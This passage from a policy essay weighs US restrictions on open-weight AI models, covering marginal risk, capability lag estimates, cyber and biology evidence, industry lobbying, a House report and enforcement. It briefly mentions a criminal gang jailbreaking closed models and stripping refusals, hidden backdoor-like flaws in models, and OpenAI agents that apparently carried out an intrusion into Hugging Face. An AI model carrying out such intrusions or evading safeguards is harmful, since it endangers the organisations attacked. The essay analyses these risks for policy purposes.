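The best-known federal measures do not directly address modifying models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act might affect some people who modify them, depending on whether altering and republishing a covered system counts as deploying it. As of 4 December 2026, no federal bill to prohibit uncensoring or to require a licence for fine-tuning appears to have become prominent, but a little-noticed bill, or a clause in a longer one, could contain such a rule.

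## How much danger open release adds

Whether open-weight models need a law of their own depends on what people can do with them that they could not do already. This difference is called marginal risk, and NTIA found too little evidence on it in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most earlier studies of misuse had not compared open models with the alternatives. Researchers had shown that an open model could help with a crime, but not that it helped more than a search engine or a closed model would.

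For a single release, the definition is:

*Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not*

Analysts can estimate the total damage with or without the release by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the share that succeed and by the average damage per successful attack, then adding up the results for every kind of attacker. Without the release, attackers would still have closed models, older open models, ordinary hacking tools and whatever other developers publish soon afterward. Defenders are present in both cases, and they may also use the new model if it is released.

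Suppose an extortion gang tries to break into 100 small firms a year. It has an older open model with the refusals removed. Whenever it finds a jailbreak for a closed model, it can also use that model for a few days before the developer closes its account. Another developer then releases a stronger open model.

| What the gang can use | Successful break-ins a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 2 |
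| Ordinary tools and the older open model | 5 |
| Those, plus occasional use of the closed model | 8 |
| Those, plus the new open model | 12 |

Suppose a gang that can already hack commits 12 break-ins a year with the new model and would have committed 8 without it. The model's marginal risk is the 4 additional break-ins a year, or $2 million if each one costs the victim $500,000.

The answer also depends on what other people do. If the closed developer shuts down accounts so quickly that the gang gets nothing from its model, the starting point drops to 5 break-ins and the new release adds 7. Better safeguards on closed models therefore raise the marginal risk of open ones. If the firms use the new model to find and fix their own flaws, the gang may manage only 9 break-ins, and the release adds 1. If a third developer would have published an equally good model three months later, the release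 adds 4 break-ins a year for only three months, or about one in total. But if the new model is cheap enough for the gang to attack 1,000 firms at the same success rate, the gang manages 120 break-ins.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider how much danger that one release would add, while Congress, deciding on a rule, should consider how much danger all the releases the rule would stop would add together. Suppose twelve developers publish one after another, each with a slightly stronger model than the last. Each can truthfully say that its own release added little, although the twelfth model is far more dangerous than the first.

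### The case for restriction and who makes it

The argument for restricting open weights needs four premises:

1. Open-weight models will become capable enough to help people do serious harm.
2. Nobody can undo the release of such a model.
3. The release would add a lot to what attackers can already do.
4. A US limit would reduce that added danger.

Hardly anyone prominent defends all four in public. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander asked who was leading the campaign against open weights and answered that nobody had admitted to it. Among the large companies, Anthropic comes closest to defending all four. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

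In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei said his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this second respect, because it is hard to apply guardrails or monitor use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

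Amodei accepts that release is irreversible and treats the size of the added danger as something to measure. He rejects the fourth premise for the policy then under discussion, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Compulsory testing differs from a ban, but the difference may shrink as models improve. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add monitoring and try again. Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to pass, although Amodei mentions new training methods that might help. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, he praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If no developer can make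 such a model safe to publish, compulsory testing would stop its release.

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, made a stronger claim in October, saying of open models that "by definition, there's more risk with them" (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*). That can't be true by definition, since a weak open model may add nothing to what a criminal already has. Princen also leads some of Anthropic's sales efforts, and open models compete with its products.

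Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, thinks the commercial motive explains Amodei's whole position. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reported that on 22 November he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Amodei's explicit opposition to a ban counts against this, and so does his consistency. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands", and added that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. But even if LeCun is wrong about motives, the incentive matters, because closed developers would find compulsory tests easier to pass. Some defenders of open weights have commercial interests too. The Straits Times noted that Jensen Huang's campaign for open weights fits Nvidia's interests, because they widen the market for its chips.

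### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations have estimated how many months open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was three months and 7 points.

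CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a statistical model in which an AI model's chance of solving a benchmark task depends only on the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. A 400-point lead in ability means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which is why the lag is about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about four months in cybersecurity, shorter than the lag in overall ability.

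*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, reports two tests of hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

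A later analysis by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI cybersecurity index and covers a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

| Evaluator | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
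| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek's own results implied V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The model scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a well-known public set of programming problems, but 44% to 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers can leak into its training data, so private tests are usually the better guide. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

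The evaluators also compare different things. Epoch AI averages over a series of leading open models, while AISI tests individual models and CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. A lag in months also doesn't show how much more capable the best closed models are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already at 60. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot's model was about six months behind. He thought the lag had shortened but that each month now brought more progress.

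*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could build attacks on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

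By mid-2026, open models were already useful for some kinds of attack, but they had not matched the large jump that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April. With a lag of four to seven months, an equivalent open model would have arrived between August and November. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump, and no government appears to have published an evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A strong result for that model on the Chrome test would largely settle the first premise for hacking. A lag that grew to a year or more would weaken the case for acting soon.

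### Time to prepare

A common reply to calls for restriction also relies on this lag. If open models stay half a year behind, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals get an equally good model without safeguards. AISI describes the lag as a preparation window, and Alexander makes a similar argument about the danger that AI itself might turn against people.

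This reply depends on defenders getting access to the closed models and acting in time. In mid-July 2026, only approved American institutions had access to Mythos 5, so most hospitals and small firms could not use it themselves to prepare. Browser makers can send a fix to most users within days, but factories and hospitals often run equipment that nobody updates for years. The reply would be much stronger with evidence that organisations install most important fixes within four months.

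The measured lag also probably overstates how much protection closed models give. CAISI tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Criminals normally get the public version, which blocks many requests. An open model five months behind may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the newest closed one.

### Why irreversibility matters

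Even the companies that signed July's statement in favour of open weights accepted that published weights cannot be recalled. AISI notes that this permanence also has a benefit, because a business can build on an open model without worrying that the provider will change or retire it.

The danger from a released model can shrink over time, even though the release is permanent. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws, and each fix works against every attacker once users install it. Instructions for making a dangerous virus stay dangerous for much longer, because people can't be made immune in a few days.

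The irreversibility of open release is mainly a reason to test models before publishing them. A developer can do little about a problem it finds after publishing, whereas waiting two months and finding no problem only loses two months of benefits. Waiting helps only if somebody runs good tests, and most developers apparently do not. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

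### Evidence from hacking

Laboratory tests suggest that open models could increase the number of attacks as well as their success rate. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro through the simulated network cost AISI an estimated $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, a gang can afford many more attempts.

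Even intact refusals would not have stopped that gang. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Kimi K3 also helped with such work.

These tests still differ from real crime because the simulated network has no security staff and few defensive tools, its designers built in a route for attackers to find, and attackers aren't penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. Many small firms have networks like this, though major banks do not.

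There is little public evidence of real attacks using open-weight models. The clearest early case is from July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that it linked to the Russian hacking group APT28. The software used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for searching infected computers and copying documents. It accessed the model through Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. The commands were routine, and experienced hackers could have written them in advance, so the marginal risk here was probably close to zero.

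A month later the security company ESET said it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that the ransomware was their own experiment, and it had no known victims.

The better-documented attacks involve closed models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed because it could see the requests, and it closed the accounts. Nobody can monitor privately run copies of open-weight models in the same way, so researchers should expect to hear about fewer attacks that use them, even if such attacks are just as common. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small.

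Defenders also have access to open models and have begun to use them. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself during an intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion. The companies behind the July statement argued that broad access favours defenders. Amodei replied that the opposite seems at least as likely.

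In software security, the open release of a strong model could help either defenders or attackers more. Defenders can check their code before publishing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it, but attackers need only one flaw that somebody has left open. To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether attacks on ordinary organisations succeed more or less often in the months after such a release. Nobody appears to have published that measurement.

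Some warnings concern models far below the frontier. In October, Anthropic said small models might soon run botnets (networks of hijacked devices) that copy themselves from one household appliance to another, as Bergen and Mackenzie reported. If that prediction is right, limiting only the most capable models would not prevent such botnets.

### Evidence from biology

AI models first matched experts on open-ended written questions in biology and chemistry in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But answering questions is easier than growing a virus, and laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

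The best direct test is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted a series of tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it.

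People with AI did somewhat better at four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though chance could explain the gap. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models of mid-2025 could turn novices into virologists. They could not rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The study also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from advice on a difficult step. The models tested are now more than a year old, and given the lags measured above, open models have probably passed them in general ability.

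The trial measured how much AI helps people beyond what they can find on the internet. To decide whether to restrict open weights, policymakers need to know how much open models add to what closed models already provide. A better trial would give one group a current open model with its refusals removed and another a closed model with its safeguards on. If the first group did much better, the case for restricting releases would be far stronger. If both did equally well, it would be hard to justify treating open models differently.

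CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, which is some reason to expect a difference in the danger they pose. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

Amodei's strongest argument, in the statement that Anthropic published, is that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. He presents this as a worry that testing could confirm or dismiss, and the trial gives it little support so far.

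Alexander is less alarmed, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent. In Astral Codex Ten he notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make small attacks slightly worse long before it makes enormous ones possible. He predicts that this warning would lead governments to ban open weights. But the median is a poor guide, since one successful pandemic could outweigh every failed attack on the list. Alexander concedes that there may be no small attack in time to serve as a warning, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast.

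### What a US limit could change

Even if open release adds a lot of danger, a US limit helps only if it changes which models attackers can get. Opponents argue that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing models whatever the US does. This was a strong argument against limits on American developers in late 2026, because an attacker who could not get Amazon's Ergo could download Kimi, which was stronger. The argument would be weaker if an American company were about to publish a model clearly ahead of every Chinese one, because stopping that release would keep attackers from getting a better model, at least for a while.

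Limiting American businesses' use of Chinese models would do even less to prevent misuse, for the reason Amodei gives. It might still address the separate fear that those models have hidden flaws. How far the government could make hosts or foreign sites remove files is a question of enforcement.

The reply also assumes that American policy has no influence on what Chinese laboratories can publish. Amodei disputes this, arguing that stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Chinese models, including open ones, without restricting publication. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, measures against it would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. The effect would be smaller if Chinese laboratories owe their progress mostly to their own research. Nobody outside these companies has measured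 how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from distillation.

A joint limit by the US and China would achieve more than an American one. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. Chinese companies don't release the weights of every model they build. Epoch AI's May table lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. If more Chinese developers kept their strongest models closed, for commercial reasons or on Beijing's orders, limits on American releases would matter much more than they did in 2026.

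## What restrictions would cost and whether they could be enforced

A limit that prevented only a little misuse might still be worth having if its drawbacks were small. Opponents say the drawbacks would be large, and many of them also doubt that the government could enforce restrictions. The second objection can weaken the first, because a ban that everybody evaded would place almost no burden on users. But the burden would depend on who complied, and honest companies probably would while criminals would not.

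### The case against restriction

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 states the case most fully. Early reports listed thirty-two signatories, and more signed later. According to Forlini, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted a version signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, and Microsoft then published it with a longer list that included OpenAI. The August edition, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), names 273 companies and organisations, including Google, Amazon, Hugging Face and DoorDash, but not Anthropic. The letter never mentions China, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, pointed out, so a company could sign it and still support a ban on Kimi.

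The signatories first argue that open models increase competition. Any host can offer an open model, so hosts have to compete on price, and the signatories expect more competition in chips and applications too. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a paper for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. Most customers did not switch, so a ban that year would have cost them less than that. Some probably had good reasons to pay more, such as better answers.

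Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or gets into a dispute with the government. Anthropic's customers had no copies of their own to use when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

The argument about privacy is similar. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. Customers who use a model through a host lose some of this benefit, since the host may be able to see what they type.

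Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. The studies of data filtering and tampering described earlier could not have been done through an ordinary chat service. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who called open development "vital to academia".

The claim that openness improves security is weaker. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can read the code and report its flaws. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code to find a back door. Outsiders can run any test on an open model without the developer's permission, which is useful, but they may still miss a hidden flaw. Amodei also rejected the signatories' claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

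Ramaswamy and Perault warn about "bans in disguise", meaning rules that open developers cannot obey. Their example is a law requiring developers to revoke licences, which open-source developers have no legal power to do. They want the law to punish harmful use instead, and to put most duties on the company that sells the finished product. In April they were reassured that nobody in Congress was calling for a ban on open-source AI, but by July the White House was debating one for Chinese models.

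On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, made the latest appeal to lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It said companies across many industries benefit from these models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini notes that Nvidia may depend more on customers who run open models as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which signed the letter, builds its coding product on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups whose costs would rise without cheap models. Closed-model companies have the opposite interest. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*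 (2026) warned that cheap Chinese models could turn the leading American ones into expensive niche products. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, and Forlini suggests it may have done so because it fears a government that decides which models companies may offer.

### How much cheaper and how widely used

Park (2026) reported on the news site Forkast in July that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some gaps were much wider. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, so a company that sent 10 billion input tokens a month would have paid $1,400 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $50,000 for GPT-5.5.

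That comparison is between a small, fast model and a flagship. To find out what a ban would cost, the company should compare DeepSeek with the cheapest permitted model that does the job well enough. It should also compare the cost of completing a task, because a weaker model may need more attempts. Someone who runs the model privately pays for machines and engineers, which the price per token doesn't include.

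Most usage figures come from OpenRouter. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that the share of American companies' tokens going to Chinese models tripled between mid-January and July. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish report, cover traffic from all countries.

| Source | Period | Whose tokens | Share going to Chinese models |
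|---|---|---|---|
| Park | First half of 2025 | Business customers | 4.5% |
| Park | Peak week by mid-2026 | Business customers | 46% |
| Wallstreetcn | July 2026 | American companies | About 58% |
| Yicai Global | 7–13 September 2026 | All users | 48% |
| DonanımHaber | Around 1 December 2026 | All users | About two-thirds |

Park's and Wallstreetcn's figures for the summer differ by more than 10 percentage points, probably because the two sources define a business customer differently, but both show the same rapid rise. They are good evidence that developers who can easily switch between models have been choosing Chinese ones.

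OpenRouter's usage figures are a much weaker guide to the whole American economy. A bank that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, so its requests don't appear in the figures. Leaving out such customers makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. The figures also leave out privately run copies of Chinese models, which has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which error is larger. A few customers with automated coding tools can also use more tokens than thousands of small firms.

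A model's share of tokens also differs from its share of spending. In the week that DonanımHaber describes, one DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens at about $0.0094 per million input tokens. If all of them had been input, customers would have paid about $940,000, which would buy only 188 billion input tokens from GPT-5.5. Output costs more, so the real bill was higher, but token counts can still make a cheap model look more important than it is. Chinese models on OpenRouter may also run on American servers, so the traffic alone doesn't show that any data went to China.

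### The House investigation

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the most detailed official case for limits on Chinese models. During a seven-month inquiry, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence because the report has a classified annex.

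According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also asked whether American open-weight policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They seem to have started with a firm view on distillation, since their April letter opening the inquiry into Airbnb already referred to "large-scale theft" of American capabilities (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

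Airbnb told the committees that it used Alibaba's models in customer support, Yeni Safak reported, and DoorDash had approved and deployed several Chinese model families. Both companies, like Anysphere, said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and Uren wrote that they found Chinese models competitive on all four. These cases show why a company might choose a Chinese model, but three companies picked by investigators can't show how common that choice is. To estimate that, the committees relied partly on OpenRouter's August figures.

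Cost was "a major part" of the attraction of Chinese models, as American models cost up to 30 times more per token. The committees did not estimate the cost of running a model privately. They concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. In a letter to DoorDash quoted by Quartz (2026), the chairmen had acknowledged that Chinese models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization".

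The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment small American phone companies kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees point out that a model is harder to trace than equipment because people can rename it and build it into other products. But it should be cheaper to replace, because there is no physical equipment to remove. A company that rents a model through a host may only need to change a setting and repeat its tests, while one that has fine-tuned its own copy may need months to switch.

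Their argument about dependence rests on more than low prices. They say Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because of state investment and subsidised computing, and that commercial terms are already tightening for large users. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

#### The security claims

The committees' first security claim is that a Chinese model may behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren called this "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, as saying that companies would "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. But DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs,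 outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks each file against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would expose tampering after release, but not a flaw the developer trained into the original model. Limiting what the model may do protects better against such flaws.

The committees also warn that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous to everyone. In September an unnamed American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lag in cybersecurity. But five months is hardly different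 from six, and Barry's analysis put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The committees' evidence is more troubling for what it suggests about the absolute ability of Chinese models than for what it suggests about the lag.

Their most concrete example comes from South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is more serious than earlier ones involving open-weight models, but it doesn't show what the attacker could have done with a different model. It is also little reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen, since a rule for American businesses would not have stopped an attack on Korean banks.

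#### What the committees want

The report contains 12 recommendations. According to Smalley and Yeni Safak, the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them. Companies would have to meet a standard for disclosing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product. Other proposals include systematic testing of Chinese models and penalties for illicit distillation. Despite their warnings, the chairmen do not appear to have called for a general ban on private use. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

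### Enforcement from the developer to the private copy

In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers change as a model moves from its developer to a private computer.

If the courts allowed it, officials could order an American developer not to publish a model. They cannot do the same to Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai, but they can make it harder for those companies to train new models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. An American developer might try to release a model through a foreign partner, and anyone with a copy of the weights could leak them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers,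 and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Even if officials could fully control American developers, earlier releases and all Chinese ones would remain available.

Download sites are easier to reach. The main one, Hugging Face, has belonged since September to Nvidia, an American company that needs export licences for its chips. Nvidia has campaigned for open weights but would have strong reasons to obey an order. The site could quickly delete Moonshot's own page and block exact copies, which have the same hash. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes the hash, so the site would also have to look for derivatives. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had already counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March. Staff could not rely on uploaders' labels for long, and comparing weights takes more work and can produce mistakes.

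After a takedown, users could still get the files from foreign sites, including ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, or directly from one another, but they would lose a convenient and fairly trustworthy source. Copies from strangers are more likely to contain malware, so downloading could become more dangerous. War on the Rocks, a security-policy site, proposes that Congress extend software liability law to the distribution of models, and raises the question of whether sites such as Hugging Face should have to check the integrity of the files they serve. Such checks would leave the models available and might catch altered files, but they would not catch a flaw hidden in the original weights.

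Cloud hosts are the main route to the largest models. A host that sells access to Kimi knows which model it is running and who pays for it, so officials could check its compliance. But there are many hosts to check, and DonanımHaber reported that more than 40 offered a single DeepSeek model through OpenRouter. Customers could also switch to a foreign host. If that host were in China, their prompts would go there, which is the danger the DeepSeek order was supposed to reduce. Or they could rent an American server and load the model themselves. The server's owner normally doesn't inspect what customers run, and requiring it to do so would intrude on many lawful users.

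Large business users would mostly comply, since they have lawyers, auditors and customers who ask about compliance. Their main difficulty would be finding out which models they use, because a company may buy a product from a supplier that bought a renamed model from someone else. A bill of materials would help if every supplier in the chain knew the model's origin and reported it. Small firms are harder to check, and some would keep using a restricted model because nobody had told them about the restriction.

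Nobody could efficiently police private copies, since a small model can run on a laptop without an internet connection. Most of the proposed laws would leave these copies legal. The copies would become less useful as better models appeared, but their owners could get newer models from abroad.

### A ban that covers hosts and large firms

Suppose Congress bars American hosts from storing or running Kimi K3.1 Pro and its derivatives, and bars companies with more than 1,000 employees from using them, but leaves private copies legal.

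A large bank that switched from Moonshot's Kimi to an American model for answering customers would pay more per token and have to repeat months of testing. In return, it would avoid any flaw that Moonshot might have hidden in Kimi, provided that none of its suppliers still used the model. The bank would also depend less on Beijing and more on the American company it chose.

The law still allows a start-up with twenty employees to use Kimi, but the start-up can no longer rent the model from an American host and can't afford machines that could run it. It can pay for a closed model, accept a weaker open one or send its customers' data to a foreign host. Although the law exempts small firms, it removes the cheapest way for most of them to use a model this large.

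A university researcher who studies hidden behaviour in Kimi can keep a downloaded copy, but she needs an exemption if her university has more than 1,000 employees and counts as a company under the law. Without one, the ban stops some of the people most likely to discover whether the security fear is justified.

The ban would barely affect an extortion gang that already runs an uncensored copy of a model on stolen or foreign computers. A less skilled criminal who relied on an American host would lose easy access and might give up. But if he switched to a private copy, the police would lose the host's records of what he did.

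This ban would therefore mainly reduce hidden flaws and commercial dependence in large firms, and would reduce casual misuse a little. People who obey the law would bear most of the losses in price competition, privacy and research. Whether the ban is worth these losses depends mainly on how likely the hidden flaws are, and there is little public evidence on that. A narrower rule for power grids and payment systems, where a flaw would do the most damage, would keep much of the security benefit with smaller losses.

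### Paying for an American alternative

The committees propose a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power and shared testing facilities. Federal agencies would promise to buy the resulting models. Developers would also get lawful access to leading American closed models for training, in effect approved distillation. Uren thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would fight this access because it would help competitors copy some of their models' abilities. He supports the initiative because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as well as Washington hoped.

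Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz propose something similar, a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would offer researchers and start-ups cheap computing power, data and testing tools. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. The signatories of the July letter also asked for public support for computing and shared training resources. Many of these supporters would benefit directly from the money or the protection.

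Matching Chinese prices may be more feasible than one would expect from the 30-fold gap. Hosts get open weights free, so their prices mostly reflect the cost of running the model, and an equally efficient American model could cost about the same to run. Somebody would still have to pay for training, and again every few months as the model falls behind. Government grants could cover part of this, but customers would not switch just because a model was American. Amazon's Ergo is already free and American, but it is weaker than Kimi.

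If the initiative worked, it would address the dependence concern fairly well, since companies could keep the low prices and control they want without relying on Beijing for the next version. It would partly address the fear of hidden flaws. American models can contain them too, and companies that stayed with Chinese models would be no safer, but officials could question an American developer and customers could sue it.

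Government funding for American open models would not stop criminals from using Kimi or DeepSeek, and a stronger American model could give them a better tool, so the conditions attached to the money would matter. The government could support open models and still limit some of the danger by requiring developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data and pass outside tests before release. A safe harbour with weak conditions would increase the danger, because developers would have less reason to be careful.

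CNAS opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wants better evidence about those risks and direct action to weaken China's AI developers. If that action slowed Chinese releases, American models could catch up more easily and defenders would have more time to prepare. It would also hurt American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models, because those models would improve more slowly.

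## What the First Amendment allows

A court could strike down a restriction even if companies would obey it. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts apply it to books, films, video games and some computer code. No court appears to have decided whether it protects model weights.

### Are weights speech?
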